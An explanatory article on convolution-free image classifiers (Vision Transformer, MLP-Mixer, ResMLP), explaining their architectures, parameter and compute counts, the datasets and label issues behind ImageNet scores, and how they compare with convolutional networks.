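# Image classifiers without convolution (Vision Transformer, MLP-Mixer, ResMLP) and how they compare with convolutional networks

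## What convolution assumes, and how image classifiers are scored

Image classification is the task of giving a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "ant". The picture is stored as a grid of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), or about 150,000 in all. An image classifier turns those numbers into one score per label and picks the label with the highest score. A neural network does this calculation in a stack of layers, each with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training changes the weights a little at a time, over many labelled images, so that the correct label scores higher.

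Through most of the 2010s, the best image classifiers were convolutional networks (CNNs), whose layers slide small filters over the image. In 2020 and 2021, researchers built classifiers without convolution, first the Vision Transformer (ViT) and then MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, and reported accuracies close to or above those of CNNs. The significance of these results depends on what convolution contributes, which datasets and training methods were used, and how compute is measured.

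### A convolutional layer

A filter is a small grid of weights. At each position on the image, the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. Here is a grey image with a dark left side (0) and a bright right side (1), and a filter of three by three weights:

```
image          filter        output
0 0 0 1 1     -1  0  1       0 3 3
0 0 0 1 1     -1  0  1       0 3 3
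0 0 0 1 1     -1  0  1       0 3 3
0 0 0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1
```

In the top left position the filter covers only zeros, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, its right-hand column lies on three ones and the sum is 3, so this filter detects vertical edges that go from dark to bright. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, so that each row of the image reads 0 0 1 1 1, the response also moves one place to the left and each row of the output reads 3 3 0.

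Training sets these weights. In practice, a layer has many filters, and each produces its own output grid, called a channel. Each filter in the next layer spans all of these channels. A one-by-one filter covers a single location, so it combines channels without mixing information between locations. Stacking layers widens the area that each output depends on (two layers of three-by-three filters cover five by five pixels), and most CNNs also shrink the grid over successive layers. In a typical case from *EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019), the grid starts at 224 by 224 with 3 channels and ends at 7 by 7 with 512.

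This design assumes that each output depends only on neighbouring pixels (locality) and that the same nine weights apply everywhere (weight sharing). A dense layer, which has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, would need 225 weights for the toy example and about 2.5 billion to map one 224-by-224 grid to another. The filter has nine weights in both cases. Weight sharing also produces translation equivariance, which means that the output shifts when the input does, as with the moving edge above. Whole networks are only roughly equivariant, because many layers move their filters two pixels at a time and because images have borders.

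An inductive bias is an assumption, made before training, that favours some solutions over others. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, describes locality, two-dimensional neighbourhoods and translation equivariance as "baked into each layer" of a CNN. The Vision Transformer has far less of this bias and must learn the spatial relations between parts of the image from scratch. If the assumptions fit photographs, a CNN should need fewer training examples. They also have a drawback, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (Bourceanu, De La Fuente and colleagues, 2025): small filters need many layers to relate distant parts of an image, while a transformer can do so in its first layer.

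### The convolutional baselines

Deep CNNs became practical with residual connections. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared plain networks of 18 and 34 layers and found that the deeper one had a higher error rate, 28.5% against 27.9%. It also did worse on its own training images, which rules out overfitting. In principle, the deeper network could have matched the shallower one, because its extra layers could have passed their input through unchanged. Residual connections make this easier to learn. A residual block computes y = F(x) + x, so the layers F only have to learn a correction to their input x, and if their weights are near zero, the block outputs x almost unchanged. With these connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's barely changed. ViT and MLP-Mixer also use residual connections.

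Normalization, the other standard ingredient, rescales the values inside a network to keep them in a steady range. During training, batch normalization rescales each channel using its average and spread across the current batch of images, so the result for one image depends on the others. Group and layer normalization use only values from the same image.

Five families of CNN recur in the comparisons. ResNet, designed by He and colleagues, has the number of layers in its name (ResNet-50, ResNet-152). *Big Transfer (BiT)* (Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues, 2019) introduced BiT, a ResNet with group normalization that is first trained on a very large general dataset; its largest version has 928 million parameters. Tan and Le built EfficientNet by taking a small network found by automated search and increasing its depth, width and image resolution together, from B0 up to B7. For RegNet, Radosavovic,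 Kosaraju and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, trained hundreds of randomly drawn networks and found that the good ones shared a simple rule in which the number of channels grows roughly linearly with depth. NFNet, from *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (Brock, De and colleagues, 2021), drops normalization and keeps training stable by limiting any update that is large relative to the weights it would change.

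### The datasets and their labels

Almost every comparison reports accuracy on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the model scores the labelled class highest, so one percentage point is 500 images.

Researchers use two larger datasets for training. ImageNet-21k is public and has 14.2 million images in about 21,000 classes. JFT is private to Google. Its JFT-300M version has around 300 million automatically labeled images in 18,291 classes, and Kolesnikov and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the labels are noisy. Later versions have about 3 billion and 4 billion images. People outside Google cannot rerun experiments that depend on JFT, and these experiments provide much of the evidence for networks without convolution.

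The ImageNet-1k labels are also flawed. The original annotators saw each image with one proposed class and answered whether that class was present, so a photograph of a desk might be labelled "monitor", "mouse" or "lamp". Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues collected new labels for the validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). They used several models to generate candidate labels and had five people judge each one, which produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. Under these "Reassessed Labels" (ReaL), an answer is correct if it matches any of the image's labels. In linear fits, each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old labels corresponded to 0.86 points on ReaL for the weaker half of their models and 0.51 points for the stronger half.

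The class "desktop computer" illustrates why. Most images in this class also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that chose at random among the correct answers would score about 30%. The best models scored 71% because they had learned which of the correct answers the original procedure tended to record.

In August 2026, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues published a more thorough relabelling in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of images had more than one valid label, and 3.8% contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes. Corrections on this scale can change how models rank. On the original labels, EfficientNetV2, a convolutional successor to EfficientNet, scored 0.33 points higher than the largest SigLIP2 model tested, which learned from images paired with text. But on the new labels, EfficientNetV2 scored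 0.76 points lower. A half-point lead on ImageNet-1k is therefore weak evidence that one architecture is better than another.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNet-V2 to test whether a decade of tuning had fitted models to one particular set of test images. It has 10,000 new images, collected by closely following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by around 12% on the new set, though Beyer and colleagues cite later work that traces the drop to an accidental statistical bias in the replication. The ranking of models hardly changed, which is reassuring, but less so for rankings across architectures, because every model in the experiment predates ViT. The new images also have the same kinds of labelling faults as the old ones, and Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of them have wrong labels.

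### From training to a score

Many of the main results come from networks trained in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns from a large general dataset such as JFT-300M. In fine-tuning, researchers replace its last layer with one for the target classes and continue training on the target dataset, often at a higher image resolution. Common targets include ImageNet-1k and the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), whose score averages results on 19 tasks with 1,000 training images each. Some VTAB tasks use ordinary photographs, some use medical or satellite images, and a "structured" group involves tasks such as counting objects or estimating depth.

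Fine-tuning changes the whole network, so it partly measures how well the network adapts. A linear probe freezes the network and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs, so it tests what those outputs already contain. A few-shot test uses only a few labelled images per class, and can be run either way. Dosovitskiy and colleagues fit a linear model to frozen outputs because it is quick. Kolesnikov and colleagues fine-tune the whole network, and their BiT model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet-1k with five images per class.

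Classifiers can also differ in their training recipe, which includes the optimizer (the rule for updating weights), the schedule, regularization (measures against overfitting) and augmentation. Augmentation alters the training images so that the network is rarely trained on the same one twice. Cropping and mirroring are mild forms; stronger ones include MixUp, which blends two images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. Some recipes add distillation, in which a "student" network is trained to match the output scores of a "teacher". A convolutional teacher could pass some of its behavior to a student without convolution, which makes the two kinds of network harder to compare.

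How a network is trained can affect its accuracy more than its architecture does. Tan and Le list ResNet-50 at 76.0% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, while Brock and colleagues list it at 78.6%. In the smallest NFNet, two architectural changes added 0.9 points and three data augmentations added 2.3. When Radosavovic and colleagues retrained EfficientNet-B5 with their own plain training recipe, its error rose from the published 16.7% to 21.5%, and a RegNet that needed less computation had a lower error.

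Training every network with the same recipe makes the comparison fairer, but the recipe can still favor some networks over others. Brock and colleagues found that EfficientNets do much worse when plain stochastic gradient descent replaces the optimizer they were designed around. The RegNet recipe uses stochastic gradient descent.

### Four ways to count cost

A bigger network usually scores higher, so a comparison has to hold some measure of size, computation or speed fixed. The number of parameters indicates how much memory the weights take up. FLOPs (floating-point operations) measure the arithmetic needed to process one image, though many vision papers count a multiplication and the addition that follows as one operation. Accelerator time is the time training takes on specialized chips. Google's papers give it in TPUv3-core-days, the number of processor cores multiplied by days. Throughput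 is the number of images a trained network processes per second.

These measures can rank the same two networks differently. The throughput figures below come from *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020).

| Measure | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 26 million | 5.3 million | Tan and Le |
| FLOPs per image | 4.1 billion | 0.39 billion | Tan and Le |
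| One training step, TPUv3 | 41.6 ms | 51.1 ms | Brock and colleagues |
| Images per second, Nvidia P40 | 536 | 510 | *Compounding the Performance Improvements of Assembled Techniques in a Convolutional Neural Network* |
| Time for 64 images, Nvidia V100 | 53 ms | 34 ms | Radosavovic and colleagues |

EfficientNet-B0 needs about a tenth of the arithmetic, yet it takes longer per training step and is slightly slower on one graphics chip. On another chip, with different software, it is clearly faster. Running time also depends on how long the chip spends moving intermediate results in and out of memory, and Radosavovic and colleagues found that the size of those results can predict running time better than FLOPs do. Tan and Le's search minimized FLOPs without targeting any particular hardware, so we should expect EfficientNet to look best on that measure.

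Parameter counts are especially misleading for ViT, which cuts the image into square patches and applies the same weights to each. Using smaller patches gives the model more of them to process but hardly changes the number of weights. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) measured the Base-size ViT with patches 8 pixels wide at 86.5 million parameters and 78.5 billion FLOPs. With patches 64 pixels wide, it has slightly more parameters, 95.3 million, but uses only 0.93 billion FLOPs, about 1/84 as many. Among the model families they compared, EfficientNets gave the best accuracy for a given number of parameters or FLOPs, while Swin Transformers, which use attention, gave the best accuracy at a given throughput.

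Accelerator time avoids some of these problems because it includes the time spent on operations the hardware runs inefficiently, but it also depends on the training recipe. Dehghani and colleagues reproduce training curves for a wide ResNet on JFT-300M under a short and a long schedule. The short schedule gives higher accuracy early on but ends at a significantly lower accuracy, so the same architecture can look quick to train or accurate depending on the schedule.

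## How the Vision Transformer, MLP-Mixer and ResMLP classify an image

All three networks cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector called a token, and pass the tokens through a stack of layers with the same structure. Each layer first passes information between places in the image (token mixing), then recombines the numbers within each token (channel mixing, because each number is a channel). After the last layer, the network condenses the tokens into one vector, and a classifier converts that vector into class scores.

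All three networks mix channels in almost the same way. They apply a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), here two dense layers with a nonlinearity between them, to each token separately. They differ in how they mix tokens: ViT uses self-attention, MLP-Mixer uses a second MLP, and ResMLP uses a single matrix.

### From pixels to tokens

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16. The image divides into 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 in all, and each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The network strings these numbers out into one vector and multiplies it by a learned matrix E. The product is the token. Every patch goes through the same matrix. In the Base size of ViT and Mixer a token has 768 channels, so E has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. (The patch and the token have the same length by coincidence. In the Large size a token has 1,024 channels.)

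The image is now a table with 196 rows, one per patch, and 768 columns, one per channel. It keeps this shape through every layer, whereas the grid in most CNNs shrinks. A model's name includes its size and patch width, so ViT-B/16 is the Base-size ViT with 16-pixel patches.

### Attention in ViT

The transformer was originally a network for translating text, and its tokens stood for words. Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the words with image patches and otherwise changed the network as little as possible. Before the first layer, ViT adds a class token to the table and a position embedding to every token. The class token is a learned vector that starts out the same for every image and brings the number of tokens to 197. The classifier uses only this token's final state, which represents the whole image. The position embeddings are also learned vectors, one for each of the 197 places.

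Without position embeddings, ViT would give an image the same scores if its patches were shuffled, because nothing else in the model depends on their order. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 this way and measured 61.4% accuracy on ImageNet with five labelled images per class, against 64.2% with position embeddings. So the patches contain most of the information this test needs, even without their order. Embeddings built from rows and columns, or from the distance between patches, scored 64.0%. The researchers suggest that the schemes scored similarly because a 14 by 14 grid is small enough for any of them to learn. The class token is optional, since averaging the patch tokens worked about as well once they adjusted the learning rate.

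A self-attention layer computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average over all tokens, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of i's query and j's key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function exponentiates token i's scores and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The new vector for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

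Suppose there are only three tokens, and the first token's scores for them are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three tokens' values in some channel are 1, 5 and 3, the first token's output in that channel is about 2.2. A different image would produce different queries and keys, and therefore different weights.

One set of weights per layer would be restrictive, so ViT-B runs 12 of these calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own matrices and works with vectors of 768 / 12 = 64 numbers. A last matrix combines the results:

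```
q = z Wq     k = z Wk     v = z Wv
A = softmax(q kᵀ / √64)
head(z) = A v
MSA(z) = [head1(z), head2(z), ..., head12(z)] Wo
```

Here z is the table of tokens and A is a table of 197 by 197 attention weights. Dividing by √64 keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The whole network is then

```
z0  = [class token; x1 E; x2 E; ...; x196 E] + positions
z'  = z + MSA(LN(z))        first half of each layer
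z'' = z' + MLP(LN(z'))      second half of each layer
y   = LN(class token after layer 12)
```

LN is layer normalization, which rescales each token by the average and spread of its channels. The "z +" terms are residual connections. The MLP widens each token from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies GELU, a smooth nonlinear function that pushes negative values towards zero, and then narrows the token back to 768.

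These sizes determine the number of parameters. The query, key, value and output matrices each have 768 × 768 weights across all heads, for a total of 2,359,296 per layer. The MLP in each layer has 2 × 768 × 3,072 = 4,718,592 weights, so the twelve layers have 84.9 million. The patch embedding adds 0.59 million parameters, the class token and position embeddings 0.15 million, and the biases and normalization 0.12 million. The total is 85.8 million, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues round to 86 million. A linear classifier for 1,000 classes would add another 0.77 million.

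Only the position embeddings, about 0.2% of these parameters, are specific to a position in the image. ViT applies every other matrix in the same way to all patches. Like a convolutional layer, it therefore uses the same weights everywhere in the image, but it does not assume that only neighbours matter.

### Two MLPs in MLP-Mixer

Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues (2021), several of whom had also worked on ViT, removed attention as well as convolution in *MLP-Mixer*. Mixer uses the same patches, layer normalization, residual connections and channel-mixing MLP as ViT. To mix tokens, it applies the same kind of MLP across patches, separately for each channel.

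In the table of 196 patches by 768 channels, a row is one patch and a column is one channel. A column can be pictured as a 14-by-14 image that shows how strongly that channel responds at each place. The channel-mixing MLP takes one row at a time. The token-mixing MLP takes one column at a time, maps its 196 numbers to 384 hidden values, applies GELU, and maps the result back to 196 numbers:

```
U[:, c] = X[:, c] + W2 GELU(W1 LN(X)[:, c])     for c = 1 ... 768
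Y[p, :] = U[p, :] + W4 GELU(W3 LN(U)[p, :])     for p = 1 ... 196
```

Each of the 196 positions has its own weights in W1 and W2, so the network can distinguish them without position embeddings. After the last layer, it averages the 196 tokens instead of using a class token, and passes the average to a linear classifier.

All 768 channels share one token-mixing MLP. This is unusual, since even CNNs that filter each channel separately learn a different filter for each. Separate MLPs would need 768 times as many weights, about 116 million per layer. Tolstikhin and colleagues tried separate MLPs and saw no noticeable improvement. They also tried giving the MLP several channels at once, which raised scores on a five-shot test by less than one or two points.

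Mixer-B/16 has 12 layers. In each layer, token mixing uses 2 × 196 × 384 = 150,528 weights and channel mixing uses 4,718,592, the same as in ViT-B/16. The 12 layers therefore have 58.4 million weights. Adding 0.59 million for the patch embedding and 0.09 million for biases and normalization gives 59.1 million, consistent with the published 59 million. Nearly all of the difference in size from ViT-B/16 comes from token mixing, which uses 1.8 million weights across the 12 layers, compared with 28.3 million for attention in ViT-B/16.

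### One matrix in ResMLP, and a gate in gMLP

A group at Facebook simplified token mixing further. Touvron, Bojanowski and Caron (2021), in *ResMLP*, replaced attention with a single matrix A of 196 by 196 weights and no nonlinearity. The new value of a channel at one patch is a fixed weighted sum of that channel's values at all 196 patches. As in Mixer, all channels share the matrix. With patches as rows, a layer computes

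```
Z = X + Aff(A Aff(X))
Y = Z + Aff(GELU(Aff(Z) B) C)
```

where B and C are the two matrices of the channel-mixing MLP. Aff is an affine rescaling that takes the place of layer normalization. It multiplies each channel by a learned number α and adds a learned number β. Layer normalization has to compute an average and a spread for every token of every image. Aff computes neither, and after training it can be folded into the matrix next to it, so it adds nothing to the running cost. Touvron and colleagues report that training without attention was stable enough to allow this. The Aff at the end of each half starts with a very small α, so at first the residual connection carries the tokens through almost unchanged.

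ResMLP needs no position embeddings, for the same reason as Mixer, and it also averages the tokens at the end. Its smallest version, ResMLP-S12, has 12 layers and tokens of 384 channels. Each layer has 38,416 weights in A and 1,179,648 in B and C together. The 12 layers have 14.6 million weights in total, and the patch embedding, the classifier and some small terms bring the model to 15.4 million parameters. A larger version, ResMLP-B24, has 24 layers of 768 channels and 115.7 million parameters.

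gMLP came out in the same month as Mixer and ResMLP, in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021). It also has a learned patch-by-patch matrix, but it uses the matrix to control a gate. The layer widens each token and splits its channels into two halves, Z1 and Z2. It mixes Z2 across patches with a matrix W and a bias b, and then multiplies the result, entry by entry, by Z1:

```
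output = Z1 × (W Z2 + b)
```

A final dense layer restores the token's original width. Like A in ResMLP, the matrix W is the same for every image, but the multiplication lets one part of the image strengthen or suppress the signal from another, which a weighted sum cannot do.

### Weights from the image and weights from training

The main difference between ViT and the MLP networks is that ViT calculates its token-mixing weights from each image, while the MLP networks learn theirs in training and then keep them fixed. The survey *Transformers in Vision* (2021) draws the same distinction between attention, which it describes as a filter calculated from the input, and convolution, whose filters stay the same for any input. ViT-B/16 computes 12 × 12 × 197 × 197, or about 5.6 million, attention weights for each image. Mixer-B/16 has 1.8 million fixed token-mixing weights and ResMLP-S12 has 0.46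 million.

In a photograph of a dog, the dog's head might be in the top left patch and its tail in the bottom right. In ResMLP, one entry of A sets the weight of the top left patch's contribution to the bottom right one, whatever the patches contain. In ViT, the weight depends on how well the query from one patch matches the key from the other, so an attention head can give large weights to the dog's patches, wherever they are, and small weights to the grass between them.

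The contrast is sharpest for ResMLP, whose token mixing is strictly linear. Mixer's weights are also fixed, but GELU sets the outputs of some of the 384 hidden units close to zero for a given channel and image, so one patch's influence on another varies with the content. The gate in gMLP has a similar effect.

### Cost and image resolution

Attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of scores. For N tokens of D channels, a ViT layer needs about 12ND² multiplications for its learned matrices and 2N²D to compute the scores and averages. At ordinary image sizes the second term is small, about 4% of the total for ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels. The two terms are equal when N = 6D, which for ViT-B/16 means 4,608 patches, or a square image almost 1,100 pixels wide.

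Measured speeds partly agree with this. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues timed their models, the quadratic growth only began to appear in the largest ones at the highest resolutions. Tolstikhin and colleagues' timings show the slowdown in ViT-L/16, which processes 280 images per second per core at 224 pixels, 80 at 384 pixels and 32 at 512. Between 224 and 512 pixels, the number of patches grows 5.2 times and the speed falls almost ninefold.

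Mixer's computation grows linearly with the number of patches, because the hidden width of its token-mixing MLP (384 in the Base size) does not have to grow with the image. ResMLP's matrix has one weight for every pair of patches, so the computation for that part grows quadratically, as in attention.

Fine-tuning at a higher resolution usually raises accuracy. A CNN needs no change for this, because its filters slide over a grid of any size, but ViT's position embeddings must be adjusted. With the patch size unchanged, an image of 384 by 384 pixels gives a grid of 24 by 24 patches, or 576 in total. The attention matrices work with any number of tokens, but the network has learned position embeddings only for a 14 by 14 grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate these embeddings to fit the larger grid, as one would enlarge a picture.

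In the MLP networks the weights themselves depend on the grid. Mixer's matrix W1 takes exactly 196 inputs, but a 448-pixel image supplies 784. Tolstikhin and colleagues divide the larger image into four quarters of 196 patches each and build a token-mixing MLP with an input and hidden layer four times as wide. They fill the new matrices with four copies of the old weights, one for each quarter, and set the remaining entries to zero. When fine-tuning begins, token mixing therefore operates on each quarter separately, and the network has to learn the connections between quarters. The method works only when the image width is multiplied by a whole number, so it can be used for 448 pixels but not 384.

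With the enlargement, Mixer's computation no longer grows linearly with the number of patches, because the hidden width also grows with that number. The table shows the effect of increasing the image size from 224 to 448 pixels per side, which quadruples the number of patches. The figures follow from the published layer sizes and assume this enlargement for Mixer and a full-size matrix for ResMLP.

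| | ViT-B/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResMLP-S12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-mixing weights per layer, 224 pixels | 2.36 million | 0.15 million | 0.04 million |
| Token-mixing weights per layer, 448 pixels | 2.36 million | 2.41 million | 0.61 million |
| All parameters, 224 pixels | 86 million | 59 million | 15 million |
| All parameters, 448 pixels | 86 million | 86 million | 22 million |
| Multiplications per image, 224 pixels | 17.6 billion | 12.6 billion | 3.0 billion |
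| Multiplications per image, 448 pixels | 78.5 billion | 67.1 billion | 14.2 billion |

By this count, Mixer's arithmetic grows 5.3 times, more than ViT's 4.5. In practice the slowdown seems to be smaller. The measured throughput of Mixer-L/16 falls by a factor of four, from 419 to 105 images per second, perhaps because the chip handles large matrices more efficiently.

Touvron and colleagues keep ResMLP's input images at 224 pixels when they fine-tune it on other datasets, although some of the networks they compare it with use larger images. Smaller patches cause the same problem as larger images. Halving the patch width to 8 pixels increases ResMLP-S12's parameter count from 15.4 to 22.1 million but barely changes a ViT's.

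### Whether the networks are free of convolution

Tolstikhin and colleagues write that Mixer uses neither convolutions nor self-attention. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of the convolutional network, objected on Twitter that it was not exactly "conv-free". According to Aman Arora and Habib Bukhari in *Is MLP-Mixer a CNN in Disguise?*, he argued that the first layer, which Tolstikhin and colleagues call a per-patch fully connected layer, is the same as a convolution with 16-by-16 filters that move 16 pixels at a time. He also argued that the remaining layers are convolutions with one-by-one filters.

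ViT, MLP-Mixer and ResMLP all begin with a convolution. They multiply every patch by the same matrix E, which is what a convolution does when its filters are as wide as a patch and move by a full patch at each step. The Mixer code that Tolstikhin and colleagues print in their appendix builds this layer with a function named "Conv". This convolution is limited, however, because the filters never overlap, the network uses them once, and they account for 1% of the weights in Mixer-B/16.

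The second part is also true, but it is weaker evidence. One-by-one filters do not combine information from different positions, so channel mixing in all three networks fits the description. Token mixing fits only if the table is transposed so that patches are treated as channels. Tolstikhin and colleagues concede the general point and describe Mixer as "a very special CNN" in which token mixing is a convolution whose filter covers the entire image. But a 14-by-14 filter on a 14-by-14 grid has only one position, so it does not slide, and it does not favour neighbouring patches over distant ones. Token mixing therefore makes neither of the usual assumptions of convolution.

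Writing a convolution as a matrix makes the difference concrete. Take a row of five tokens and a filter with three weights a, b and c. The convolution is the matrix on the left, and a token-mixing matrix of the ResMLP kind is on the right:

```
b c 0 0 0        a11 a12 a13 a14 a15
a b c 0 0        a21 a22 a23 a24 a25
0 a b c 0        a31 a32 a33 a34 a35
0 0 a b c        a41 a42 a43 a44 a45
0 0 0 a b        a51 a52 a53 a54 a55
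```

The zeros correspond to locality, and the repeated letters along the diagonals to weight sharing. A 3-by-3 convolution on the 14-by-14 grid can be written as a 196-by-196 matrix with the same structure. If the patches are numbered row by row, the output at patch i depends on patches i − 15, i − 14, i − 13, i − 1, i, i + 1, i + 13, i + 14 and i + 15. Patches on the border have fewer neighbours. Of the 38,416 entries, 1,600 are not zero, and they take nine different values. ResMLP learns all 38,416 entries freely. It could learn the convolutional pattern, and Touvron and colleagues report that some of its early layers partly do, but nothing in the design requires it.

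Mixer and ResMLP have more freedom than a CNN in space, but less across channels because they apply the same spatial pattern to every channel. A full 3-by-3 convolution learns a separate filter for every pair of input and output channels. With 768 of each, it has 5.3 million weights, more than an entire layer of Mixer-B/16. Tolstikhin and colleagues point out that an ordinary CNN is therefore not a special case of Mixer.

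"MLP-Mixer: An all-MLP Architecture for Vision" also reports training Mixer-B/16 and a ResNet-50 on JFT-300M after rearranging every image in the same way, an experiment that shows how the two designs differ. One version shuffled the order of the patches and the pixels within each patch. Mixer learned exactly as well as before, because this shuffle only renumbers the rows and columns of its matrices, but ResNet-50 lost much of its accuracy. The other version shuffled all the pixels of the image together, which breaks up the patches. Mixer's accuracy then fell by about 45% and ResNet-50's by about 75%. Mixer's drop shows how much it relies on its one spatial assumption, that the pixels within a patch belong together. This assumption comes from the patch embedding, the layer that LeCun rightly called a convolution.

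Lucas Beyer, who helped design both ViT and Mixer, defended the "conv-free" label. Ross Wightman, who maintains a widely used library of image models, said the question "boils down to semantics", and Arora ends up agreeing with him. "Convolution-free" is literally wrong about the first layer but accurate about token mixing, where a CNN would use sliding filters.

### Attention can reproduce a convolution

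A year before ViT, Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019) proved in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* that self-attention with suitable weights can perform a convolution, under certain conditions. A self-attention layer with K² heads can express any convolution with K-by-K filters (nine heads for 3-by-3 filters) and up to min(D_h, D_out) output channels, where D_h is the length of the vectors each head produces and D_out is the layer's number of output channels. The theorem assumes that attention scores can depend on the relative position of two tokens, through an encoding with at least three dimensions. It also assumes that the filter moves one step at a time and that zeros surround the image.

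The proof constructs the weights. Each head takes charge of one position in the filter, for example "one step to the right". To make a head put all its weight on the token at a chosen shift Δ, the construction sets the query and key matrices to zero, so that the content of the image has no effect, and gives a token at shift δ the score

```
score = -α (|δ - Δ|² + constant)
```

The score is highest at δ = Δ. As α grows, softmax moves all the weight to that token. With α = 46, the value Cordonnier and colleagues suggest, any other token receives at most about 10⁻²⁰, which is negligible in computer arithmetic. Expanding the square shows that three dimensions are enough, because the score is, up to a constant, the dot product of (|δ|², δ1, δ2), which describes the relative position, and −α(1, −2Δ1, −2Δ2), which belongs to the head. Each head now outputs one neighbour's vector, multiplied by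 the filter weights for that position through the head's value and output matrices. The layer adds up the heads' outputs, which gives the convolution.

That proof uses single pixels, or more generally points on a grid, as tokens. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to tokens that are patches, with the convolution still acting on the original pixels and able to cross patch borders. For filters K pixels wide and patches P pixels wide, the construction uses (2⌈(K − 1)/2P⌉ + 1)² heads, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 16-pixel patches and the usual filters of 3, 5 or 7 pixels, it uses nine heads, because these filters reach no further than the eight surrounding patches. With single pixels as tokens, a 5-by-5 filter would need 25 heads. The paper also proved that, with patches as tokens, eight heads are too few for some convolutions.

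Li and colleagues conclude that ViT can express a convolution and does poorly on small datasets because of how it generalizes. They call their theory realistic because ViT-B has 12 heads, but the original ViT does not meet the theory's other conditions. It adds absolute position embeddings to the tokens, and Li and colleagues say their construction fails in that case because position and content can no longer be separated in the attention scores. The theorem for patches also requires each head to be as wide as the whole token, which is 768 numbers in ViT-B, but the real heads have 64. Under the earlier theorem, heads of this width could express a convolution with 64 output channels over the grid of tokens, if the position encoding were relative. ViT may still be able to imitate a convolution, possibly by using several layers, but the theorems do not show that it can.

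They also do not show that attention is an efficient way to do it. Cordonnier and colleagues trained a six-layer attention network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, and gave every head an adjustable centre and width, as in the proof. It reached 93.8% accuracy, the same as a ResNet-18 with a similar number of parameters, but needed 6.2 billion operations per image, compared with 1.1 billion for the ResNet-18. In the early layers, the heads settled on a grid of places around each token, much like a convolutional filter. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each head was limited to averaging over one adjustable region. In versions with a freely learned position encoding, however, some heads in the early layers still learned to select single neighbours.

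### Swin, ConViT and hybrids

Many later networks combine features of the two families. Swin, which Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses attention but brings back several of the assumptions of a CNN. It starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels and lets each token attend only to the others in its window of 7 by 7 tokens. Every second layer shifts the windows by about half their width so that information can cross their borders. Between stages, Swin merges each two-by-two group of neighbouring tokens into one, which shrinks the grid from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7, as in a typical CNN. Because the windows have a fixed size, the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of tokens. Swin also adds a learned number to each attention score that depends only on the relative position of the two tokens, the kind of encoding that the theorem of Li and colleagues covers. Swin belongs with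 the attention networks because it has no sliding filters after the patch embedding and computes its mixing weights from the image, but since its windows build in locality, it is not evidence that a network can do without it.

*ConViT* (2021) replaces some of ViT's attention layers with layers that also take position into account. It sets their initial weights with the construction of Cordonnier and colleagues, so these layers begin training as approximate convolutions. This adds no convolution to ViT's architecture, but it gives the untrained network a preference for neighbours, which training can then change.

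Hybrids apply convolutional layers to the image before attention begins. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built several by running the image through most of a ResNet-50, which amounts to dozens of convolutional layers, and giving ViT the resulting grid, with each location as one token. They write such a model as R50+ViT-B/16, where 16 is the factor by which the ResNet has shrunk the image.

Published tables do not always mark these differences. HaloNet follows the layout of a ResNet but replaces its 3-by-3 convolutions with attention over nearby locations. Tolstikhin and colleagues list it among the attention-based models, although the version they chose for their comparison keeps some of the convolutions.

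## The inventors' own benchmark tables

The papers that introduced ViT, MLP-Mixer and ResMLP in 2020 and 2021 each include a table comparing the new network with the best existing image classifiers. Newer models have since passed most of the scores in these tables, but the tables are still of interest as the first evidence that a classifier without convolution could compete with the strongest CNNs.

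### ViT against BiT-L and Noisy Student

Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared ViT with two CNNs that held the records at the time. BiT-L, a ResNet with 928 million parameters, was trained on labeled images from JFT-300M, as ViT was. Noisy Student, a very large EfficientNet, was trained on labeled images from ImageNet and on JFT-300M images without their labels.

The largest model, ViT-H/14 (632 million parameters), reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet. BiT-L reached 87.54%, and Noisy Student reached 88.4%, or 88.5% in a slightly improved version. Pre-training took 2,500 TPUv3-core-days for ViT-H/14, 9,900 for BiT-L and 12,300 for Noisy Student.

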